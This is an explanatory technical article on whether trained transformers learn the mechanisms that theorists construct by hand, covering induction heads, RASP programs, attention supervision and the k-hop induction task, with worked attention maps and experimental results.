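# Do trained transformers learn the mechanisms that theory constructs? Tests on synthetic tasks

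## Attention maps, hand-built transformers and what a match would show

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, by repeatedly passing information between positions. Nearly all large language models use this architecture. To study what transformers can compute, theorists set the network's weights by hand and prove that the result solves some task. Experimenters start from random weights and use gradient descent to adjust them, step by step, to reduce the error on examples. When both have worked on the same task, researchers can inspect the trained model to check whether it computes the answer in the same way as the hand-built network, called the construction. The evidence is most often an attention map, a table of numbers showing how much each position draws on every other.

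### Attention, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. This second vector is the positional encoding, and it gives the network access to the order of the input. An attention head then multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three weight matrices, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the scaled dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

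$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Models that generate text need the mask, since they predict each token from the ones before it. The attention map is the matrix of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one head on one input. Row $i$ shows which positions position $i$ takes information from.

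A layer runs one or more heads in parallel and adds their outputs to $x_i$. It then usually applies a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and adds that result too. Only attention moves information between positions. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the results of early layers stay available to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream.

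Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, so many proofs use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or divides it equally among ties. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that, of the variants in the literature, only softmax is widely used in practice. A trained model can therefore approximate a predicted map of zeros and ones but cannot match it exactly.

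### An induction head built by hand

In the induction task, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token at each position and output the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this in small trained language models and named them induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended this work to large models, where these heads appear to play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing its weights.

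*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives the example string b a e b c a b e b d e a. The final a is at position 12, and the earlier a's are at positions 2 and 6. Only the later of these two counts, and the token after it, at position 7, is b.

Two layers with one head each are enough to compute this. In layer 1, every position has to attend to its predecessor. If the positional encoding contains both $j$ and $j^2$, the weights can produce the attention score $2(i-1)j - j^2$ from position $i$ to position $j$, which equals $(i-1)^2 - (j-(i-1))^2$. The score peaks at $j = i-1$ and is lower by at least 1 everywhere else. The head copies the token at $i-1$ into an unused part of the residual stream at $i$, so each position then holds its own token and the one before it. Position 1 has no predecessor and receives a blank.

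In layer 2, each position uses its own token as both query and value, and the copied predecessor as the key. The final a therefore matches the two positions preceded by an a, 3 and 7. A small bonus of $j/n$, where $n$ is the string's length, breaks the tie in favour of position 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
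| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Layer 1: attends to position | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Token copied from there | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |
| Layer 2: weight in the row of position 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer-1 map is a line of 1s just below the diagonal. The last row of the layer-2 map has a single 1, at position 7, and the value there is b.

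With softmax, position 7 gets only about 18 percent of the final a's attention weight in layer 2, because its score is 1.58, compared with 1.25 at position 3 and at most 1 elsewhere. Multiplying the query matrix by 30 raises that share above 99.9 percent. Longer strings need a larger factor because the bonus separates neighbouring positions by only $1/n$.

The parts used here come from *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of techniques for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. It covers arithmetic and logic in feed-forward networks, averaging and retrieval in attention heads, and ways of joining these into complete networks. It lists four methods just for fetching the content of position $q$. One needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the longest input, one needs vectors whose length grows logarithmically, and two need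 only a constant length. Under hard attention, all four produce the same attention map, although their weights have little in common.

### What a construction proves

The two-layer network above shows that some setting of a transformer's weights solves the induction task. It does not show whether a smaller network could also solve it, or whether training would produce these weights.

Constructions are often larger than necessary. For random sequences in which each token depends on the previous $k$ tokens, theorists had a three-layer transformer that works for every $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then proved that two layers are enough. Ruling out smaller networks requires a lower bound, which must hold for every possible setting of the weights.

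Such a bound exists for the induction task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can solve the task only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the input length $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and about $\log n$ bits.

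The proof turns the transformer into a strategy for a communication game. Alice holds $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and Bob holds an index $i^*$. Alice may send one message, and Bob must then work out the bit $f_{i^*}$. No strategy succeeds on all inputs if the message has fewer than $k$ bits. Together they form the string $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \dots e_k f_k\,?$, in which Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" at his index and to 0 elsewhere. The correct induction output at the final "?" is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at that position is a ratio of two sums over the string, and the terms from Alice's positions don't depend on anything Bob holds. Alice can therefore add up her terms and send the totals in a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Bob adds his own terms and obtains the answer, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$, which is about $n/2$. The argument fails with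 a second layer because, after layer 1, the vectors at Alice's positions also contain Bob's neighbouring symbols.

Gradient descent can fail to learn a solution from data even when a model can easily express one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial language in which every sequence is one symbol repeated. For any number of symbols, hand-picked weights can make the prediction error arbitrarily small. But when the researchers trained a model with 106 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. They attribute this to the output layer, which acts as a bottleneck for the training signal. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can recognise regular languages, the sets of strings that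 a finite-state machine accepts. However, transformers are hard to train on such machines' tasks, so they learn less than the proof shows they can express.

The induction head is one of the few constructions with some theory of how transformers learn it. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps can produce it, one for each of three weight matrices. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in another simplified architecture, training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. They also measured how long training takes to produce the head, and found that this time grows with the square of the input length. Both results depend on a modified network, and the first also depends on training the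 matrices in a fixed order. There is still very little theory for constructions in general. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, give what they call preliminary bounds on the number of examples needed to learn constructions written in C-RASP, a small language of counting operations.

### The experiment in five steps

Proofs seldom establish what a network will learn in training, so researchers train networks and examine what they learn. They choose a task, build a transformer for it, prove that the construction works, train another transformer on examples, and compare the two. Bietti and colleagues did all five steps.

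The task uses sequences of characters that mostly follow fixed statistics, estimated from a small Shakespeare corpus. But in each sequence, a few trigger characters each get a randomly drawn successor, which then follows them every time. Once a successor has appeared, a model can predict it, but only by looking back at the earlier text. The construction stores pairs of vectors in the weight matrices. A matrix of the form $\sum v u^\top$ returns approximately $v$ when multiplied by its partner $u$, provided the different $u$'s are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in many dimensions are. One matrix pairs each position with the one before it, another pairs each trigger with a copied version of it, and a third pairs the attended token with the prediction of that token.

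The trained two-layer model predicted over 99 percent of the successors correctly when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. The lower bound alone does not explain this failure, because a single head with vectors of length 128 and only 16 bits of precision has a product $hmp$ of 2,048, far above the sequence length of 256. The theorem therefore does not rule out a one-layer solution that training did not find.

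In the trained two-layer model, the first head attended to the previous token and the second mainly to tokens that had followed the trigger earlier, as the construction predicts. Two networks can both be called "induction heads" and still have different attention maps on the same string. The map predicted here differs slightly from the one in the table above because a trigger has the same successor throughout a sequence, so this construction needs no tie-break and spreads its weight over all earlier occurrences.

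### Levels of agreement

Accuracy is the weakest evidence that two networks work the same way. Yang and colleagues construct transformers for two versions of the induction task, one returning the most recent successor of the current token and the other the most frequent. On their example string ACABDACDCA, the two rules give the same output at nine of the ten positions. If few strings in a test set distinguished the rules, a model that followed one would also score well under the other.

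Comparing attention maps at every layer reveals more. Elhage and colleagues note that models with positional encodings in the residual stream can use a second algorithm for induction, based on arithmetic with positions. Layer 1 could fetch the position of the last earlier a, which is 6 in the example, and layer 2 could attend to the next position. The layer-2 row for the final a would then look exactly as in the table, and only the layer-1 map would differ. Different maps can also produce the same behaviour, as a great many do for balanced brackets.

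An attention map also omits the size of the vectors a head moves. Elhage and colleagues observed that when an induction head has no match, it attends to the first token and contributes nothing. They therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which makes this attention appear faint on the map.

Comparing the weights themselves is difficult because, as Elhage and colleagues describe, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two identical mechanisms may therefore have entirely different numbers in their matrices. Bietti and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the embeddings at random values in a simplified model and training only the matrices that matter. They could then measure what fraction of the construction's pairs each trained matrix returned correctly. The matrices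 did learn the intended pairs, but the previous-token matrix learned those for the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones, probably because a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence and the head doesn't need to reach any further.

Causal tests change a part of the network while it runs and measure the effect on the output. In the construction, layer 1 only prepares the keys for layer 2. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in a trained model by deleting the layer-1 heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping layer 2's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. Deleting the induction heads themselves has a drastic effect, even in language models trained on ordinary text. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models of 0.5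 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance on an artificial prediction task without these heads, whereas deleting as many randomly chosen other heads did little harm. This shows that the models need the heads for the task, but not which of the possible induction algorithms the heads carry out.

### Why the tasks are synthetic

All these comparisons require a prediction. On the induction task, anyone can compute the correct output for any string and, as an intermediate step, the position it comes from. Sanford and colleagues used such positions to interpret the attention maps of models trained on the k-hop task, a chained version of induction. For ordinary text, there is no equivalent way to compute the correct positions. Elhage and colleagues inspected their attention heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but cautioned that one passage could not justify much confidence.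 They then used random tokens repeated three times, where the usual statistics of language don't help with prediction.

Generated data also rules out memorisation as an explanation. Bietti and colleagues drew 512 new sequences for every training step and measured accuracy on each batch before training on it. But the networks in these studies are often much simpler than those used in practice. Elhage and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

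## Programs that predict attention maps: the RASP experiments

Writing a construction as weight matrices, as for the induction head above, becomes laborious for longer algorithms. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) therefore introduces the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a small programming language in which every operation represents a part of a transformer. A RASP program for a task predicts how many layers and heads a network needs to solve the task in the same way, and what each head's attention map looks like on any input. The paper tests both predictions on trained networks.

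### The operations

A program begins with two sequences of length $n$. `tokens` is the input, and `indices` is the list $0, 1, \dots, n-1$. They represent the token vectors and positional encodings that enter the first layer. Each later step builds another sequence of length $n$ or an $n \times n$ matrix.

Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1` or `tokens == "a"`, compute each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position in existing sequences. They represent the feed-forward network. RASP hardly restricts them, because a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function.

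The operation `select` determines which positions pass information to which. It takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a comparison such as "equal" or "less than". The result is a selection matrix $S$, in which $S_{ij}$ is 1 if $k_j$ and $q_i$ satisfy the comparison and 0 if they do not. The operation `aggregate` then averages a sequence of values $v$ over the selected positions in each row:

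$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}} .$$

Together, the two operations represent an attention head. The predicted map is the selection matrix with each row divided by its number of 1s. A softmax head can approximate this map by giving all selected positions the same high score and all others a very low one. The sums run over the whole input because RASP describes encoders, which are transformers without a causal mask. If a row contains no 1s, `aggregate` returns a default value. A softmax head has no exact equivalent because its weights always sum to 1.

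The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the 1s in each row of a selection matrix. RASP implements it using `select` and `aggregate`, so it does not represent a separate part of the network.

### Two programs worked by hand

The program for reversing a string has two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", the network first has to find the length. Every position selects all three positions and averages the sequence $(1, 0, 0)$, which has a 1 only at position 0. The result is 1/3 everywhere, and the feed-forward network takes the reciprocal, 3. The queries are then $3 - (0,1,2) - 1 = (2, 1, 0)$, and the keys are $(0, 1, 2)$. The two selection matrices are

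$$S_{\text{length}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{flip}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The predicted map for layer 1 therefore has 1/3 in every cell, and the one for layer 2 is a diagonal from top right to bottom left. From top to bottom, the rows of the layer 2 map select "y", "e" and "h".

A single head in layer 1 could not produce the second map directly, because the score between two positions depends only on what those positions contain, and before layer 1 neither contains the length of the string. Position 1 would have to attend more to position 2 than to position 3 in "abcd" and do the opposite in "abcde", but its scores for those two positions are the same in both strings.

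The histogram task asks how often each token occurs in the input. If the string starts with a special beginning-of-sequence symbol, §, a single head is enough. Each position selects all copies of its own token and also position 0. On "§aba" the selection matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging the sequence $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ over each row gives $(1, \tfrac13, \tfrac12, \tfrac13)$. The feed-forward network takes reciprocals and subtracts 1, which leaves $(0, 2, 1, 2)$, the correct counts for the three letters.

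Without the §, position 0 holds an ordinary token, and the subtraction removes it from the count even where it should be counted. On "aba" the same head would return $(1, 1, 1)$. A second head corrects this by checking whether position 0 holds the same token as the current position. It returns $(1, 0, 1)$, and adding the two outputs gives the correct counts, $(2, 1, 2)$. The program therefore needs two heads when there is no beginning-of-sequence symbol.

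### Predicting the size of the network

A few rules turn a program into an architecture. Each `aggregate` becomes a head and goes in a later layer than everything it depends on. Elementwise operations add no layers. Two uses of `aggregate` in the same layer can share a head if they have the same selection matrix. The RASP software applies these rules and draws the architecture and its attention maps, but it doesn't set the weights, which later tools do. Like any construction, a program does not rule out a smaller network, and RASP does not predict how long the vectors must be.

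Besides reversal and the two versions of the histogram, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for five tasks:

- Double histogram: for each token, count the distinct tokens that occur equally often.
- Sort: put the tokens in alphabetical order.
- Most-freq: list the distinct tokens from most to least frequent.
- Dyck-1 and Dyck-2: mark each prefix of a bracket string as balanced, as still completable, or as broken, with one or two types of bracket.

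They trained four networks of the predicted size for each task, with different learning-rate settings, on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. They repeated this with one fewer head per layer and, separately, with one fewer layer. Removing a layer also removes its heads, so they added a fourth size with one fewer layer but twice as many heads in each remaining layer, and doubled the length of the vectors to match. The table gives average test accuracies in percent. It omits the histogram with § because that task's predicted network has only one head and one layer, so neither can be removed.

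| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, heads doubled | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram without § | 1, 2 | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |
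| Most-freq | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |

Reversal supports the prediction best. In slides on the same work, Weiss and colleagues report that a two-layer network reached 99.6 percent accuracy after 20 passes through the training data, while a one-layer network with extra heads and parameters was still at 39.6 percent after 50. For the double histogram, giving the remaining layer four heads and longer vectors recovers much of the accuracy lost by removing a layer, so depth explains only part of the drop.

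The smaller differences are harder to interpret. On Dyck-2, the two-layer network did almost five points worse with doubled heads, although in principle the larger network could ignore its extra heads and vector entries and compute the same function. The loss must therefore come from training, which could equally account for the other drops of a few points. The prediction for Dyck-2 also depends on how one writes the program. The three-layer version needs an extra operation that picks the highest-scoring position among those selected. Without it, the program needs four layers and up to two heads in a layer.

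Sorting shows why a program gives only an upper limit on the number of layers needed. In the first layer of the RASP program, each position counts the tokens that belong before its own to find where its token should go. The second layer moves the tokens there. The trained one-layer networks attended almost evenly to the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned a form of bucket sort. An even average over "§caba" contains the share of each letter, and because § occurs exactly once in every input, its share of 1/5 gives the length. The feed-forward network at each position can then compute that there are two a's, one b and one c, and output b at position 3. This method works only for a limited alphabet, here of 100 tokens, whereas the RASP program can sort any alphabet.

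### Networks trained on answers alone

For the eight tasks, Weiss and colleagues also compared the predicted maps by eye with those of networks trained only to output the right answers. The maps matched for the histogram with §, matched partly for reversal, and did not match for the other six, although the best networks reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on five of those six.

In the reversal network, the second layer's attention map had the predicted diagonal line. The first layer was predicted to attend evenly to the whole string, but it attended most to the last position. This is probably another way of finding the length, since the last position's index is $n - 1$ and a head can copy it. The network would then perform the same two steps as the program but carry out the first one differently.

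Each program is one of many possible solutions, so the networks in the six mismatches could still follow other RASP programs, as bucket sort illustrates. The mismatches do show that a network of the predicted size can solve the task without using the predicted attention maps.

Even the match between attention maps on the histogram task doesn't fully determine the mechanism. The paper compares the maps on the string "§aabbaabb", where each letter attends to § and to all copies of itself. If a letter occurs $c$ times, the head outputs an average of $c$ copies of that letter's value vector and one copy of §'s. The program computes the count from the share of §, $1/(c+1)$, but a feed-forward network could also compute it from the share of the letter, $c/(c+1)$, with the same attention map.

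*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes two ways to solve the histogram task. In relation-based counting, attention does most of the computation by comparing the tokens, as in the RASP program. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the tokens independently of the input, and a larger feed-forward network makes the comparison using a stored look-up table. The map in Weiss and colleagues' figure rules out inventory-based counting for that trained head, because attention that ignored the input would not single out the copies of a letter.

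### Networks trained on the maps as well

A different experiment in the same paper produced much closer matches. For the double histogram, sort and most-freq tasks, Weiss and colleagues used attention supervision, which trains a network on both the answers and the predicted attention maps. They took the mean squared difference between each attention map and its predicted pattern, multiplied it by 100 because it was small, and added it to the usual loss.

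| Task | Best accuracy, answers alone (%) | Maps match without supervision? | Accuracy with attention supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.99 | partly | – |
| Histogram with § | 100 | yes | – |
| Histogram without § | 99.97 | no | – |
| Double histogram | 99.58 | no | 99.9 |
| Sort | 99.96 | no | 99.0 |
| Most-freq | 95.99 | no | 99.9 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.67 | no | – |
| Dyck-2 | 99.85 | no | – |

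The two experiments are easy to confuse because the paper's opening figure shows a network trained with attention supervision. Its maps for the double histogram look very much like the program's. Networks trained on answers alone did not produce the program's maps for this task or for the other two supervised tasks. The supervised experiment shows that a softmax transformer can learn the program's maps and solve the task with them, but it gives no evidence that ordinary training would lead to them.

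The accuracies in the two columns are also not directly comparable. The supervised sorting network had an alphabet of 52 tokens instead of 100, and the supervised networks trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 100. The improvement on most-freq may therefore come partly from longer training. The most-freq network also had two heads in every layer, although the program needs only one in the second and third. Weiss and colleagues supervised one head in each of these two layers and left the other unsupervised, so the unsupervised heads could have contributed to the result.

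Later experiments suggest how much the right attention map helps. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies small transformers whose loss stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops suddenly. The measured similarity between the attention map and the optimal one could start to rise before the drop. Pushing the attention scores towards or away from the optimal map during training changed the length of the plateau. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a network made almost no progress on one version of a linear-map task in 10,000 steps. It converged in fewer than 1,000 steps when its attention scores were biased towards the correct pattern. Much of the difficulty in tasks like these is finding the map, which attention supervision supplies.

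### Two inputs per task

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, also compared attention maps by eye, on tasks designed to need different numbers of layers. Their transformers had no feed-forward networks, and the attention weights were scores with negative values set to zero, which need not sum to one.

In their reasoning task, the prompt lists a few questions with their answers and then repeats one question, as in "a=x b=y a=", where the correct output is x. They proved that one layer cannot solve this task, however many heads it has. The proof uses four prompts:

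| Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|
| a=x b=y a= | x |
| a=y b=x b= | x |
| a=y b=x a= | y |
| a=x b=y b= | y |

At every position, the first two prompts together contain the same tokens as the last two. One layer's output at the final "=" is a sum of one term per position, and each term depends only on the token at that position and on the final "=". The outputs for the first two prompts must therefore add up to the same vector as those for the last two. But the correct answers require x to score higher than y in both of the first two prompts and lower in both of the last two, so the two sums would have to differ.

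Chen and Zou constructed a two-layer network that answers a repeated question. The first layer copies each question and its answer into one place, and the second matches the repeated question against these pairs and returns the answer, much like an induction head. They built another two-layer network for template matching, where the label depends only on which tokens are equal, so AAB and CCD have the same label. Its first layer compares the tokens, and its second maps the resulting pattern to a label. For a task that combines the two, they constructed a three-layer network but did not prove that two layers fail.

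The trained networks performed consistently with these results. One-layer networks did no better than chance on reasoning and template matching, and two-layer networks solved both. On the combined task, two-layer networks were also at chance, while three-layer networks succeeded. Chen and Zou showed the attention maps of two-layer networks on two prompts per task. For reasoning, the first layer moved the answer and the repeated question to new positions, and the second linked those positions. For template matching, on "AAB=" and "ABB=", the two identical letters attended to each other in the first layer. Chen and Zou concluded that the mechanisms were similar to their constructions.

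However, for every task except plain memorisation, Chen and Zou set the first layer's query and key weights to the constructed pattern before training, because even networks with enough layers had trouble learning from a random start. The first-layer maps therefore show mainly that training preserved this pattern. The second layer's attention was not set in advance, so the matching step in the reasoning task is better evidence. Unlike attention supervision, this initialisation adds no term to the loss, and readers cannot detect it from the maps alone.

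Two prompts also cannot show how a network behaves on other inputs. A head that attends to equal letters in "AAB=" might not do so in strings that are longer or contain rarer letters. And maps from a single network cannot show whether training with another seed would produce the same maps.

### Replacing the eye with a score

A numerical score can cover thousands of inputs. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) wrote programs for six tasks that record which earlier tokens each step of the answer needs. They then combined the attention maps of all layers into one and measured the share of the model's attention that went to these reference tokens. One task is string reversal, although here the model writes the reversed string token by token after reading the input.

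A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a language model with about one billion parameters, correctly reversed 95.8 percent of strings of the lengths used in training, with only 8.4 percent of its attention on the reference tokens. On other lengths, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent and the attention share to 4.5 percent. For those lengths, the share was 4.6 percent for correct answers and 2.4 percent for wrong ones.

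A model with a low score may still use the correct algorithm because, as Spiegel and colleagues point out, attention to irrelevant tokens does no harm if it barely changes the head's output. They consider the correct algorithm ruled out only if the model does not attend to the necessary tokens at all. A high score also does not prove that the model uses the correct algorithm. In a task that requires keeping track of stored bits, the fine-tuned model gave the reference tokens 19 percent of its attention when it answered correctly and 38 percent when it made a mistake.

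## Following a chain of references: the k-hop induction task

Spiegel and colleagues could score attention maps because they knew which tokens each answer needed. The k-hop induction task allows a finer comparison. Every intermediate step of its solution is a position in the input, so a construction for the task predicts where each layer attends. Sanford and colleagues defined the task, constructed a transformer that solves it, trained networks of different depths, and measured how closely their attention maps followed the construction.

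### The task

The task repeats induction, and the token found by one lookup becomes the starting point of the next. For a string $X$ of length $N$,

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big).$$

$\text{find}^1(i)$ is the position that an induction head at $i$ attends to. If the token at $i$ has not appeared earlier, $\text{find}^1(i)$ is 0 and the chain ends. The correct output at position $i$, called $\text{hop}_k$, is the token at $\text{find}^k(i)$, or a null symbol if the chain has ended. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary induction task.

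In the string from the induction example, b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first hop goes from the final a to the b at position 7. The last b before position 7 is at position 4, so the second hop goes to position 5, which holds c, the answer for $k = 2$. There is no earlier c, so the chain stops. A longer chain starts at position 11 and runs through positions 9, 8, 4 and 2, which hold b, e, b and a.

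| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| find¹ | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| find² | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| find⁴ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

### Doubling the reach with each layer

A network that made one hop per layer would need $k + 1$ layers, because the first hop takes two, as in the induction head, and each further hop takes one. The construction needs far fewer because it processes all positions in parallel, and each position can use results computed at the others.

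The first two layers form an induction head that copies the position it finds as well as the token, so after layer 2 every position $i$ stores the pointer $\text{find}^1(i)$. In layer 3, position $i$ attends to position $\text{find}^1(i)$ and copies the pointer stored there, which gives $\text{find}^2(i)$. In the example, position 11 attends to position 9 and copies the pointer 8. In layer 4, it attends to position 8 and copies the two-hop pointer that position 8 computed in layer 3, which is 2. Position 11 now points four hops back, to the a at position 2.

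To attend to a stored position $p$, the network turns $p$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos\frac{2\pi p}{N}, \sin\frac{2\pi p}{N})$, and uses it as the query. Each position $j$ uses its own point as the key. The score is $\cos\frac{2\pi(p-j)}{N}$, which is highest at $j = p$. At $N = 100$, the neighbouring positions score only 0.002 less, so the network has to multiply the scores by several thousand.

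| Layer | Attends to | Stores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous position | previous token |
| 2 | find¹ | find¹ |
| 3 | find¹ | find² |
| 4 | find² | find⁴ |
| 5 | find⁴ | find⁸ |
| 6 | find⁸ | find¹⁶ |

The two right-hand columns are easy to mix up. When Sanford and colleagues compare the construction with trained networks, they associate layer $\ell$ with the pointer it stores, $\text{find}^{2^{\ell-2}}$. From layer 3 on, however, the attention map of layer $\ell$ shows the pointer stored by layer $\ell-1$.

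Their theorem states that a causally masked transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and vectors of constant length computes $\text{hop}_k$. For values of $k$ that are not powers of two, the proof adds a second pointer, which collects the hops for the binary digits of $k$. As written, this step needs more layers than the theorem allows. For $k = 3$ the formula gives three layers, but layer 3 can only add one hop to one hop, for a total of two. Each later layer at most doubles the reach, so $L$ layers cover up to $2^{L-2}$ hops. The second pointer can assemble any smaller number, so the construction works if $\log_2 k$ is rounded up instead of down, which adds one layer unless $k$ is a power of two.

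### Could fewer layers do it?

Sanford and colleagues also argue that the depth must grow with $\log k$ unless the network is wide. Their argument assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture about Massively Parallel Computation, a model in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, the machines compute on what they hold and then exchange messages that fit into their memories. Under this conjecture, the number of rounds they need to distinguish one cycle of $n$ nodes from two cycles of $n/2$ nodes grows at least in proportion to $\log n$.

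The machines can simulate a transformer in a constant number of rounds per layer. Some hold the tokens, others each compute the attention score for one pair of tokens, and the rest pass messages between them. The machines can also rewrite a graph as a string in which two hops cross one edge. They encode an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ as the nine tokens ⋆ $u$ † $v$ $u$ † $v$ ⋆ _. From a later $u$, the first hop leads to the second † and the next to the first $v$. From a later $v$, the first hop leads to ⋆ and the next to $u$.

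For a graph with $k$ edges, the machines repeat the edge list $k/2$ times and add node 1 at the end. From there, $k$ hops cross $k/2$ edges, returning to node 1 if the graph consists of two cycles and ending on the opposite side of the cycle if there is only one. A transformer that solved the k-hop task in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore solve the cycle problem faster than the conjecture allows.

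The bound gives only a rate of growth and does not show that $\log_2 k + 2$ layers are necessary. It also holds only when the vector length times the number of heads is smaller than $k$. In the smaller trained networks below, this product is 512, while $k$ is at most 16, so the bound does not apply to them.

Some related results do not depend on a conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that $L$ causally masked layers cannot compose $L$ functions in sequence if the product of the number of heads, vector length and precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. Function composition is not the same task as k-hop induction, and the bound is very weak at realistic sizes. For two layers and an input of a million tokens, the threshold is about 1.06. For a single layer, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that $k$ heads without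 a feed-forward network cannot solve the induction task with $k + 1$ hops. The proof encodes $k + 1$ bits in a string so that the hops compute whether the number of 1s is odd.

### How far trained networks could follow the chain

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks with two to six layers. Most had four heads per layer and vectors of length 128, which gives 0.4 to 1.2 million parameters. Each input consisted of the number $k$ followed by 99 random letters from an alphabet of four, with no letter appearing twice in a row. The networks had to output $\text{hop}_k$ at every position. Each network was trained on all values of $k$ from 0 to 16, where $k = 0$ means copying the input. Training took 100,000 steps, each with 32 new sequences. The error rate is the share of wrong answers at positions where the chain has not ended, measured on 100 sequences for each $k$.

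| Layers | Largest k learned with small error | Reach of the construction, $2^{L-2}$ | Reach according to the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 (the highest tested) | 16 | 31 |

Each additional layer doubled the number of hops the network could follow. Sanford and colleagues say this matches their formula, but the observed limits fit the version that rounds up. The three-layer network's error was at most 1 percent for one and two hops and rose quickly from three hops on.

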